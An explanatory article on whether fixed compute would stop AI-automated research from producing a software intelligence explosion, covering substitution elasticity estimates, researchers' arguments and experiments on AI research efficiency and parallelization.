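Cars and drivers are complements: a taxi company with ten cars gains little by hiring a hundred more drivers, because a driver without a car can't carry anyone. Fruit-picking machines and human pickers are substitutes, because a farm that is short of machines can hire more people. In AI research, labour could substitute for compute if more thought led to fewer and better experiments, but the two would be complements if every promising idea eventually needed a test that used a lot of compute.

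Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma): the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ means for the Jones law. They made research effort a combination of labour and compute for experiments, then let AI supply the labour while compute stayed fixed. In terms of λ and β, growth is hyperbolic under these conditions:

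| σ | Role of compute | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour readily replaces it | λ > β, so r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 (the "Cobb-Douglas" case) | Labour replaces it, at a cost | Labour's share × λ > β |
| Below 1 | Essential | β < 0 |

If labour can easily replace compute, Epoch AI's original threshold is correct. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each doubling of labour raises research effort by the same percentage, which depends on labour's share of research spending. If that share is one third, doubling labour raises effort by only 26%.

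If compute is essential, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Near the ceiling, effort hardly changes, so the growth rate of software falls whenever β is positive. Lasting acceleration would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

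### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by a larger proportion. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment must grow with the largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as firms do when an input becomes more expensive and they can't easily replace it. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If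 σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, though they call this result qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, the first estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7.

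Ho and Whitfill took the Cobb-Douglas case as a baseline. Besides counting papers, they estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, its compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while training efficiency across the industry grew by 1.1, which means that it tripled each year. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, they put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. If growth was steady, then:

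r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when compute and labour both grow. Labour accounts for a third of the effect, so if compute is fixed, r falls to about 0.3. The same correction reduces the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate by only a quarter to account for the lack of new compute for experiments.

The correction also reverses the projection by Chan and colleagues. It lowers their λ from 1.40 to 0.47 and leaves β at 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 35 years instead of 18 months. If full automation added enough AI labour to make research ten times as fast at the outset, the thousandfold gain would take about three and a half years, and progress would still not accelerate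 along the way.

Efficiency may have grown faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed. A later Epoch AI newsletter article gives a guess that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold rate would double the company-based estimate to 2.0, or about 0.7 after the correction. For the estimate to exceed 1 with compute fixed, efficiency would have to improve about 33-fold a year, which is within that range but well above the tenfold guess.

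### How high is the ceiling?

If σ is below 1, acceleration must eventually stop, but efficiency could improve a lot before then. Epoch AI writers used US manufacturing as a comparison, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital. The Epoch AI writers argued that if AI research were similar, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

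Davidson quotes and answers this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). In the standard formula, if compute's initial share of research spending is s, unlimited labour can speed up research by at most (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson assumed equal shares and got a limit of about six, after some rounding. The limit is very sensitive to both numbers:

| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute's share one half | Maximum speed-up, compute's share two thirds |
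|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 2.6× |
| 0.8 | 16× | 5× |
| 0.9 | 512× | 38× |

So how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate of 0.89 implies that labour and compute are complements, but with equal shares it would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast.

Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figure applies to AI. Studies of this kind typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input they have plenty of, and AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

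After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible and that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. With equal shares, a σ of 0.83 gives a limit of about 32-fold. Davidson argues that it makes little difference early on which value in this range is correct. But by the same formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

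A more fundamental reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

This reply fails if a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest training runs. Companies would use the better software in those runs too, so a fixed stock of chips could only ever run a fixed number of experiments at, say, 1% of the size of the largest runs. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Researchers can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could a decade ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

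That history may not be decisive, because experiments could have become scarcer across the industry without becoming scarcer inside the companies that make most of the advances. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that a company whose training budget rises from $1 million to $100 million per model can still use half its training compute to run 500 tests at a thousandth of full size.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI newsletter article argues that compute bottlenecks will be strong, but still puts the chance of software progress of that size at about 15%.

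### Do the largest gains depend on scale?

Near-frontier experiments matter most if small ones miss the best ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a study by a University of Chicago team that sorted past improvements by whether they help at every size or mainly in large systems. Three improvements that help at every size together cut compute by a factor of 3.5 on a small language model. The transformer cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson suggests that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

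The team trained models of only one size, 165 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so its experiments couldn't measure how any gain changes with scale. It based its classification largely on earlier papers and left out improvements made after the main training run.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI describes, Hans Gundlach and colleagues did vary the scale when they compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. To reach the same performance, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total saving from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that saving comes from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

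If the pattern holds, much of what researchers have measured as software progress came from using a few discoveries in ever larger runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of compute couldn't keep making runs larger and would have to find new improvements, so past values of r would be too high for them. But the largest runs in the study used 10^18 operations, so the pattern has to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test better training data, which may explain a large part of recent progress. AI abilities improved in the year before the newsletter article without much growth in training compute, and its author thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

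### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers might also need less compute because they choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. An AI model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip for AI.

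The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). This measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thought can replace compute. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently. But the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%.

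They then added the choice of experiments to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who had found that AI wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. If AI directed all experiments, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be worth about 15% more compute for experiments. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not sustain its own acceleration once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about a third of OpenAI's 2024 budget went to people and about two-thirds to compute for experiments.

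These tasks are also very small. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a model known for its low cost, used 2.8 million chip-hours on similar hardware, about 70,000 times the limit for a *TasteVal* attempt. The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. So there is good evidence that AI can save compute in small experiments, but no evidence yet that it can use them to predict what will work at the frontier.

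### Limits on working in parallel

More chips might not be enough to sustain the acceleration either. In the Jones law, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress at any moment. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

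Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model: the means of dividing up research, coordinating it and putting the results together. Software for running teams of AI agents is an example. At any moment, either the number of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the technology improves:

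- If it keeps up with the growth in AI researchers, the usual rule holds and progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in this model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks past data can't show where the limit lies, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. But they also share the same biases, which makes a large team less useful.

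Training runs are one of the steps that take time, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest can last three months or more. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

Erdil, the original technical paper's lead author, expected automation itself to take much longer than many in the industry did. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, from April 2025, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Erdil and Matthew Barnett also argued, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. If automation takes decades, companies will add a great deal of compute in the meantime, so the fixed-compute scenario will matter less. However, Erdil made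 the forecast a year before AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones begin to duplicate work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

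Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that randomly assign compute budgets to researchers, to measure how much a shortage of compute reduces the number of useful ideas they produce. Unlike AI companies' spending records, such experiments could separate the effect of compute from that of other changes at the same time. Other tests could measure how often algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle the question. Testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.
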